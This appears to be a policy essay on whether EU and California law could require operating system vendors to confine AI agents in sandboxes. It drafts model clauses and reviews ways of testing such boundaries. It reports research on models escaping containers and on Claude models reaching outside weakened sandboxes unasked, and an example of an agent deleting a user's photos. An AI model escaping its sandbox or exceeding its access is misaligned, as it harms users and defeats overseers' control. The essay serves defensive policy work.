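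The standards that allow self-assessment are called harmonised standards. A recognised European standards body writes them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The Open Source Initiative's *CRA standards request draft published* explains that the manufacturer can then put the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, on the product without further steps. Following a standard is voluntary, but Microsoft has a strong reason to do so because it could then avoid an outside assessment of Windows. Vendors will probably treat whatever the standard leaves out as optional.

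### The draft standard for operating systems

ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, is writing the standard for operating systems, EN 304 626. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* reports that ETSI opened the approval process for this draft and 16 others on August 13, 2026. All the comment periods had closed by early November, and the drafts now face a formal vote. As of November 11, the Commission hadn't cited any standard for the Act, according to *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. If the operating system standard isn't ready by December 2027, Windows may need an outside assessor.

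ETSI's April interim draft of the standard, *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), describes 16 typical uses of an operating system, from a Bluetooth speaker to a server shared by strangers. It rates each use on risk factors such as the sensitivity of the stored data, then lists the security measures that the system must include for that use.

The draft's description of a personal laptop would fit the accountant's. The draft gives such a laptop the highest rating for sensitive stored data, for handling untrusted input and for being run by people who may lack the skill to administer it. It also gives the laptop the highest rating for software changes, a rating reserved for systems whose use "actively encourages and facilitates the installation of frequently malicious software". Given these ratings, a reader might expect the draft to require a sandbox.

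The draft defines least privilege and says that the principle covers programs as well as people, but none of its measures requires the system to limit each program to the files it needs. The table below shows the draft's main measures for a personal laptop and how each would affect an agent that runs with its user's rights.

| Requirement in the Act | Main measures in the April draft | Effect on the agent |
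|---|---|---|
| Secure default settings | A login before anyone can use sensitive parts of the system; protected management interfaces | Little, because the user has already logged in |
| Protection from unauthorised access | Passwords, access control and separation between privilege levels | Keeps the agent from administrator functions but leaves the user's files open |
| Limited attack surface | A documented reason for every exposed interface; separation of programs' memory | Little, because the agent reads files and not other programs' memory |
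| Reduced impact of incidents | Defences against memory errors in code | Makes it harder to escape through a flaw in the kernel |
| Records of activity | A log of security-relevant events | May help someone work out afterwards what the agent did |

One measure in the draft would protect stored data generally from unauthorised access, but ETSI left it off the list for personal laptops. Another would protect management interfaces from programs already running on the machine, but would allow them to stay open where older software needs them.

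The list for phones doesn't include an app sandbox either, although Android and iOS both have one. Apple and Google could remove their sandboxes and still meet the April draft's measures, though they would struggle to justify the removal in a risk assessment. The draft appears to describe protection that almost any operating system can offer, which is understandable because it also covers thermostats.

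The draft's requirements don't mention AI agents. Its introductory pages mention AI only in an instruction not to use language models to write comments. ETSI warned that the draft would change substantially, and three of the measures were still placeholder notes. The August version, ETSI's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, still leaves hypervisors and container runtimes to a separate standard. The draft of that standard, *prEN 304 635 V1.0.1*, covers the security of containers that a manufacturer has chosen to supply. Together, the standards may therefore regulate how strong a container is without requiring Windows or macOS to have one.

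### Does the Act already require confinement?

The argument that it does can start with foreseeable use. Microsoft advertises Windows as a system for running agents, so it can hardly call that use unforeseeable. Its researchers have warned about OpenClaw, and it has since released a container that reduces the danger. On this view, a complete risk assessment of Windows would have to cover agents, and Microsoft would have to explain in it why the container is off by default.

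The Act's wording on integrity supports this argument most, because it requires a product to protect data against any change "not authorised by the user". The accountant asked for the month's invoice totals and never authorised OpenClaw to delete the family photographs.

Microsoft could answer that operating systems have always treated a program as acting for whoever started it. On this view, the accountant authorised the deletion by running OpenClaw with full rights, however unwise that was. The Act also leaves the first risk assessment to the manufacturer. Its requirement to reduce the impact of incidents refers to "exploitation mitigation mechanisms", a term that engineers mostly use for defences against flaws in code. ETSI's draft gives the term the same meaning.

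If the Act required all programs on a laptop to start confined, Windows, macOS and every commercial version of Linux would break the law on the day it applied. Legislators who intended that would probably have said so, which also counts against the broad reading. The maker of a commercial agent must choose secure defaults too, so a regulator worried about agents could reasonably start with that company.

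The Act therefore probably doesn't oblige Microsoft to confine other companies' agents by default. The case that it must confine Copilot is stronger, since Microsoft supplies both the agent and the system and decides what access Copilot gets. Windows already comes close to meeting a duty to provide confinement, so the broad reading would make more difference to Apple. A regulator could ask why macOS offers nothing comparable when agents on the Mac are just as foreseeable.

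The EU could settle the question without a new statute. The Commission could ask ETSI to add confinement to the measures for personal computers, and the Act's general wording is broad enough to support this. A vendor could decline to follow the standard, but would then have to convince an outside assessor that Windows or macOS was secure enough without confinement.

### California's age signal

California has gone further than Europe in specifying what operating system vendors must build. The California Legislature's *Digital Age Assurance Act* (AB 1043) takes effect on January 1, 2027. When a parent sets up a laptop for a child, the operating system will have to ask for the child's age or date of birth. It must then send the child's age bracket to any app developer who requests it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) lists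 four brackets: under 13, between 13 and 16, between 16 and 18, and at least 18. The developer does not receive the child's name or birthday, and nobody has to check the parent's answer against an identity document.

Large technology companies supported the bill, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. The bill bars vendors from using data from other companies in anticompetitive ways.

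The law requires vendors to supply the signal and app developers to request it when someone downloads and opens their app. A law on confinement could likewise require Microsoft to supply a container and OpenClaw's developers to use it, which would address the complaint that agent makers may ignore an optional feature. The operating system still wouldn't need to recognise agents, because their makers would have to use the container.

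Vendors have responded in time. Holwerda (2026), in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories*, quotes Microsoft's September 8 announcement of a Windows Age API, which lets apps find out a user's age group. This is some evidence that a narrow legal duty can get a common interface built quickly. But a confinement boundary is harder to build, because it has to resist software that may be trying to get around it, while the age signal has only four possible values. Places other than California are also pushing for age signals, so the response can't be attributed to AB 1043 alone.

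Utah and Texas have passed similar laws (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom*, 2025). Their App Store Accountability Acts put the main burden on app stores, which must verify ages and get parents' consent. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Brazil's 2025 law on protecting children online requires both operating systems and app stores to offer an age signal. A duty on app stores would be a poor model for confining agents on laptops, because many people install agents from a command line or a website.

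### The trouble with Linux

AB 1043 defines an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" on a general-purpose computing device. According to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026), this includes Linux distributions as well as Windows and iOS. Legislators seem to have had Apple and Google in mind, and both companies have user accounts and lawyers. Debian, a distribution run by volunteers, has no customer list and cannot stop anyone from copying the system and removing the question about the user's age.

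Open-source developers disagreed about how to respond. The small MidnightBSD project changed its licence to exclude Californians from desktop use. Developers of systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, added an optional field for a user's date of birth, and some Linux users protested against that too.

On August 27, 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature passed amendments to correct it in a second bill, AB 1856. They would exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* says the common open-source licences meet this test, so Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and others would be exempt. By August 31 the bill hadn't reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

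The exemption may be much too wide. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) observes that it covers the whole entity that distributes qualifying software, not just the software. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source programs, so they could argue that the law no longer applies to Windows or Android. No court has ruled on this argument. If a law on confinement used the same wording, Microsoft might escape the duty to confine agents because MXC, its tool for confining them, is open source.

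Other systems are hard to classify. SteamOS, which runs on Valve's handheld gaming computers, is based on Linux but comes with Valve's own closed software. PC Gamer's *Linux manages to avoid the age verification apocalypse* warned that SteamOS might still be covered. Holwerda sees little to celebrate in the exemptions. One practical reason for doubt is that popular apps could stop working properly on an exempt system if they come to expect a signal it doesn't send. Linux users could face the same problem if agent makers came to rely on a confinement interface that only commercial systems had to supply.

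European legislators had a similar dispute earlier. Open-source foundations feared that the Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2022, would impose manufacturers' duties on volunteers. Debian's developers voted to issue a public statement about it in 2023. The final Act bases its exemption on commercial activity. It exempts software that volunteers give away without earning money from it, but treats a company that sells Linux as a manufacturer even if all its code is free.

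The Act also has a category for organisations in between, open-source software stewards. These are mainly foundations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them.

### Who counts as a vendor

The two laws would treat the suppliers of operating systems as follows. The last column assumes that the exemption in AB 1856 becomes law.

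| Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act | AB 1043 as signed | AB 1043 with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, selling Windows | Manufacturer | Provider | Open to dispute |
| A company that sells a Linux distribution | Manufacturer | Provider | Exempt |
| A volunteer distribution | Outside the Act if it isn't commercial | Provider | Exempt |
| A foundation that supports the Linux kernel | Probably a steward | Possibly a provider | Exempt |
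| A phone maker that modifies Android | Manufacturer of the phone, including its software | Provider | Open to dispute |
| A cloud host that rents out computers | Usually not, unless it supplies its own operating system | Unclear | Depends on what else it distributes |

The phone maker is the easiest of the difficult cases. When Samsung changes Android and sells it on a phone under its own name, Samsung decides what the buyer gets, and the Act holds it responsible. A confinement duty could also hold Samsung responsible for the version it sells. If the duty bound only Google, Samsung could switch off a default that Google had included, though Google's compatibility rules already limit such changes. Binding only phone makers might force each of them to build a confinement boundary that Google could supply once.

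The Act may treat an operating system differently when it is supplied as part of a computer. Microsoft sells Windows separately, so Windows is clearly an operating system under the Act. Apple supplies macOS for its own computers, and a product that contains an operating system isn't automatically subject to the procedures for operating systems. ETSI's drafts suggest that it may make more sense to review such a system as part of the larger product. Apple might then argue that its product is a laptop, which it could assess without following the operating system standard. The Annex I requirements would still apply, but a confinement duty that existed only in that standard might not cover the Mac, where it would add the most.

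Cloud hosts rent out computers as a service, whereas the Act regulates products. The Act covers remote computing only where the product's manufacturer is responsible for that computing and the product needs it to work. If an accountant rents a Windows machine from a small hosting company and runs OpenClaw there, Microsoft is still the manufacturer of Windows and the host generally isn't, though the host may have chosen the settings. California's word "controls" could include this host, and perhaps also an employer that manages its staff's laptops. That wording is too broad for a duty to build confinement, because neither can add a missing feature to Windows. But either could reasonably have a duty not to switch confinement off.

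A vendor's size matters little in either law. AB 1043 has no user or revenue threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act applies even to a one-person company that sells an operating system, although small firms can use simpler paperwork and the smallest don't face fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Other technology laws depend on size, including California's SB 53, which has a revenue threshold, and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies only to designated platforms.

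A revenue threshold would spare small suppliers, but revenue is a poor measure of how many people depend on a system. A volunteer Linux distribution could have millions of users and no income. The threshold could also catch a maker of specialised industrial systems whose customers would never run an agent. Commercial supply of a general-purpose system is a better test. It would cover Microsoft, Apple, Google, Samsung and Red Hat, but not Debian or thermostat makers.

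Within that group, the duty best suits the business that supplies the finished system and chooses its default settings. For a Linux laptop sold in a shop, that could be the laptop's maker or the company behind the distribution, depending on who prepared the version the customer receives. The duty suits the kernel project poorly because the distributions decide which of the kernel's controls to enable.

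Exempting volunteer projects may leave their users unprotected, and someone who runs an agent on Debian can lose as many files as someone on Windows. But a legal duty would be hard to enforce against a project that anyone can copy, and MidnightBSD's response suggests that some volunteers would rather exclude users than comply. If the code is open, Debian can also adopt a boundary that Red Hat or another company has to build for its customers.

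## How an obligation could be worded and tested

A law that binds businesses selling finished, general-purpose operating systems must also specify what they have to build. The three clauses below illustrate possible wording for each strength of duty. They don't come from any bill, and a real statute would need more definitions.

### Three clauses

Each clause refers to a "standard boundary", which gives six guarantees about any program inside it:

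1. Files: the program can open only the folders in its confinement policy, which sets separate permissions for reading, changing and deleting.
2. Network: it can connect only to the addresses in the policy.
3. Credentials: it can't read or use saved passwords, keys or logged-in sessions unless the policy names them.
4. Other programs: it can't read or control programs outside the boundary, except through actions that the policy names, and every program it starts has the same limits.
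5. Record: the system logs the program's actions under the program's own name, and the program can't alter the log.
6. Stop: one command stops the program and everything it has started.

> *Duty to provide.* A supplier shall include a standard boundary in every edition of its operating system, at no extra charge, and shall let any user start any program inside it. The user or administrator sets the policy and may loosen it. The supplier shall maintain the boundary for as long as it issues security updates for that edition, and for at least five years after the edition goes on sale.

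> *Duty to default.* A supplier shall start every declared agent inside a standard boundary, with access only to the folders and apps the user picks and the addresses the agent's maker has published. The user or administrator may loosen the policy or lift the boundary, but the agent may not. The supplier shall keep this default on through every update for the same period.

> *Duty to enforce.* A supplier shall prevent agents from running outside a standard boundary. The user or administrator may loosen the policy up to a published ceiling, but nobody may lift the boundary. The supplier shall maintain the boundary for the same period and then give the owner a way to lift it.

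The duty to provide confinement needs no definition of an agent. The duty to apply it by default relies on declarations, because an operating system can't reliably recognise agents. A "declared agent" would be a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on the device, if its maker has declared it or a regulator has put it on a public list. The list is for well-known agents whose makers haven't declared them.

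The duty to enforce would have to define "agent" as any program that the supplier hasn't cleared as something else. Otherwise, anyone could get around the ban by not making a declaration. The clause also needs a ceiling on what can be listed, because without one the accountant could list the whole disk and every address, and OpenClaw would be confined in name only. But a regulator would then decide, for millions of people, whether an agent may ever open all of its user's documents.

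Five years is also the minimum period for which the Cyber Resilience Act usually requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws. For Microsoft, the duty to provide would do little more than make an existing promise binding. In June the company told developers that Windows would supply the building blocks for more secure agents on both consumer and enterprise systems.

### Five cases

| Case | Duty to provide | Duty to default | Duty to enforce |
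|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent in a terminal | Fails for users who never ask for the boundary | Works for declared agents but misses private scripts | Fails, because every newly compiled program would need clearance |
| A phone assistant acting in other apps | Adds little, because phones already confine apps | Limits which apps it uses, but often not what it does in them | Has the same gap as the default |
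| An agent built into the operating system | Fails, because the supplier can leave its own agent outside | Works only if the definition covers parts of the system | Works only with the same definition |
| A volunteer Linux distribution | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, and users could remove the restriction anyway |
| A cloud agent that acts only through web accounts | Fails, because the agent never runs on the user's device | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |

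Under the duty to provide, a web developer who starts Claude Code from a terminal has to know that the boundary exists and ask for it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that only 38% currently ran them in a sandbox. About half had never used one, and 60% of that group had never considered it. The survey was informal, and the share of ordinary developers who use a sandbox is probably lower because a third of the sample worked in security.

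The duty to default would cover those people, assuming Anthropic declared Claude Code, but not a script that a student wrote for private use. The duty to enforce would cover the script, but few developers would accept it, because each time they compiled their own code they would create a new program that Microsoft hadn't cleared.

On a phone, the fourth guarantee is the difficult one. *AgentBay* (2025), a paper on sandboxes that let a person take over from an agent, gives the example of a phone agent that sends "hello" to someone on WeChat by reading the screen and generating taps. A policy could allow the agent to use WeChat, but it could hardly specify which messages the agent may send, because the operating system can't judge what they mean. Finer limits depend on app developers declaring separate actions, and a clause addressed to Apple and Google doesn't oblige WeChat's developer to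 do that.

An agent built into the operating system is a hard case for the definitions. Microsoft could argue that Copilot is a feature of Windows, not a program that anyone declares or starts. One extra sentence would cover this case: "An agent includes any part of the operating system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions." Ensuring fair terms for rival agents would still require separate rules.

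The clauses bind only businesses, so as to leave out volunteer distributions. Extending the clauses to volunteers would achieve little. Debian's volunteers could package the kernel's controls behind a common interface, but it would be odd to fine them if they stopped maintaining it after three years.

The cloud agent is the worst case for all three clauses, because it runs on a server and the accountant's laptop only displays a web page. A boundary on that server would have to allow connections to the mail provider.

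*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, describes a more useful place for the boundary. The ceLLMate system checks the web requests that a browser agent sends, because any change to a website must reach the site's server as a request. Such a check could let an agent read mail but not delete it. But somebody has to work out what each of a site's requests does, and the company that hosts the agent is the natural party to run the check.

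Withholding credentials may be simpler. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however good it is at evading rules. The accountant would benefit only if the mail provider offered a key that allows reading messages but not deleting or sending them. A law covering this case would need to put duties on hosts and account providers.

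### What tight limits would cost

A tighter default policy will make more jobs fail, and people whose jobs fail will remove the boundary. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a tool that reduces what agents' add-on skills can do. In tests, removing every excessive action broke many legitimate tasks. Blocking those actions by default, but allowing them if the current task needed them, let all 249 test tasks finish and cut the number of task chains with excessive privileges from 249 to 27.

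This result supports narrow default permissions that widen for a particular job. It is less clear who should decide what a job needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* finds it feasible to compute permissions from a task's text when the task is assigned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such text can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. A law should therefore let agent makers write the policies, and require only that the operating system accept a new policy for each job.

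Prasakis also asked 33 current and former sandbox users what had been difficult. Eight named networking, eight named having to set up all their tools again, and seven named sharing files with the sandbox. About a third of current users reported no significant difficulty. Prasakis then built a sandbox that gives up some protection for convenience by automatically giving the agent access to the whole current folder, including permission to destroy everything in it. An operating system vendor could remove some of these difficulties without giving up that protection, because it controls the file windows, the clipboard and the tools that a separate sandbox has to imitate.

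Speed matters less, because Sandlock's few milliseconds per command are hard to notice and even heavier designs may be tolerable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party components apart, added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries. It also describes DeltaBox, which can save or restore an agent's state in under ten milliseconds.

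Fast snapshots would allow a seventh guarantee, that the user can undo an agent's changes to local files. The first guarantee needs it, because an agent that may change a file but not delete it can still empty the file. Undoing changes wouldn't bring back a leaked client list or an email the agent had already sent.

Agent makers can make tight limits less disruptive by training agents to use less access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to finish its work without using more authority than each task needed. On 500 new tasks, the model finished safely in 98% of attempts, up from 64% before training. Such an agent would run into a boundary less often. Tu and Tu don't regard the training as a replacement for sandboxing, and they tested only one small model.

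Accessibility tools are a harder problem because they need broad access to work. A blind person's screen reader has to read the windows of every program, and someone who can't use a mouse may rely on voice software that presses other programs' buttons. If such a tool uses a model to choose its actions, the fourth guarantee would block it by default. Its user would have to lift the limit, perhaps on a protected screen that ordinary programs can't operate. The user's tool couldn't operate that screen either, so the operating system would have to make that screen fully usable with its built-in screen reader and voice control.

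Under a duty to enforce, accessibility tools would need an exemption, and dishonest developers would claim it. Android malware has long posed as useful apps and asked for the accessibility permission. It would be better to exempt a tool from one guarantee at a time rather than from all of them. A screen reader needs access to every window, but it may need no network connection, or only one to the model that describes images. Limiting its network access this way would leave it fully useful and make it much harder for a hijacked copy to send data out.

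### Showing that a boundary works

Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, complains that the real problem behind the summer's escapes is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Whiteley works for a vendor, so has a commercial interest in how customers compare products, but the complaint seems fair. georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy*, a personal project, scores products on seven layers and finds that none does well on all of them. E2B, a hosted sandbox, gets one of the highest scores for separating the agent from the machine, yet it lets the agent read any passwords and keys in its environment. A customer who asked only whether E2B used a virtual machine would miss this.

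The simplest way to word an obligation is as a feature checklist. Prasakis compared five sandboxes using 23 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a user can block the sandbox's network access. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the job. Anyone can repeat such tests, and the results are hard to dispute. But Prasakis wrote the tests, and Prasakis's own sandbox tied for first with 19 passes. The total also gives pasting an image into the sandbox the same weight as blocking the network. Prasakis acknowledges both limits and notes that the tests measure what a sandbox can do, not how easy it is to use. They also don't measure how well the boundary resists an attack. If a law accepted such a checklist as proof of compliance, vendors would add the listed features, and a sandbox with a weak boundary could pass every test.

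Common Criteria, the established alternative, is an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against a published set of requirements called a protection profile. Many countries recognise each other's certificates, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the work for each government. NIAP, the US government body that runs the American part of the scheme, publishes a *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025). In the profile's test of how a system protects users' files, the evaluator creates two accounts, saves a file from the first, and tries to read, change and delete it from the second. The system passes if it blocks these attempts and still lets the first user change and delete the file.

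Like the old C2 rating, this test covers only protection between users, so a system that let OpenClaw delete the accountant's family photographs would pass. The profile also requires each log entry to identify who acted, but it defines this as the user on whose behalf the program was running. A certified system could therefore record that the accountant deleted the photographs. Microsoft already advertises ways to attribute activity on Windows to a particular agent, so the fifth guarantee should be feasible.

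NIAP could close both gaps without changing the purpose of the profile, which already covers confining malicious software that acts as the user. A new test could start two programs in one account, give each its own folder, and check that neither can open the other's. NIAP has made this kind of change before. Its profile for phones first listed application access control as an objective, then made it mandatory in 2015, according to the revision history in *Mobile Device Fundamentals* (2022), so vendors had notice of the requirement before they had to meet it.

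A certificate would still be weak evidence that a boundary could contain a capable agent. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* (2022) lists that earlier version at EAL1, the lowest of seven security levels. At that level, evaluators mainly check that functions work as described and make only a basic search for flaws. More thorough evaluations would take longer, and slow evaluation was one reason C2 ratings went out of date.

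Shared public tests, like those for browsers, could keep up better because a vendor could run them on every update. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) offers a good model. It compares five products on six measures, all in their default state, and does not combine the results into a ranking because different users face different dangers. It also allows a verdict of "inconclusive", which counts as neither a pass nor a fail. This is useful for little-studied products, which may have no published flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

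Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the most important difference between products, for people who run these sandboxes, was how quickly each adopted fixes to its underlying software. The delay ranged from none to more than 471 days. A supplier could meet the five-year maintenance term in all three clauses and still leave a known security hole open for over a year, so the term should also set a deadline for fixes.

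The public tests should include jobs that an agent must be able to finish, because a boundary that blocked everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least privilege in agents, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users, delays and the quality of records as well as prevented attacks. In the accountant's case, one test would check that the agent can't open last year's tax returns, and another that it can still total the month's invoices.

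Fixed tests don't adapt to a boundary the way an attacker does, so a regulator would also want adversarial testing, in which people or AI models try to break out. Two benchmarks from 2026 test models in sandboxes, though neither certifies a product. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known flaws to 18 containers and told the models inside to escape. Each container was inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still contained. At first, the best models succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels and never at the two hardest. Within two months of publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the public benchmark's range. Marchand and colleagues also keep a private set of tests, and a regulator would need one too.

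The other benchmark measures whether models leave a sandbox when nobody has asked them to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Suppliers could help at almost no cost by having the boundary give each agent a plain statement of its limits. The statement would do nothing against a hijacked agent, but it might stop a well-meaning one from using a hole in the boundary.

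For an operating system, the regulator would reverse the set-up used by Marchand and colleagues and test the strongest available models against the supplier's real boundary, with no added flaws. The boundary would fail if they escaped. A pass would count only for those models and that amount of effort, so the regulator would have to repeat the test as models improved. The law should require the supplier to fix the flaw by a deadline and penalise it for missing the deadline rather than for the escape, because fining suppliers for every escape would give them good reason to hire weak testers.
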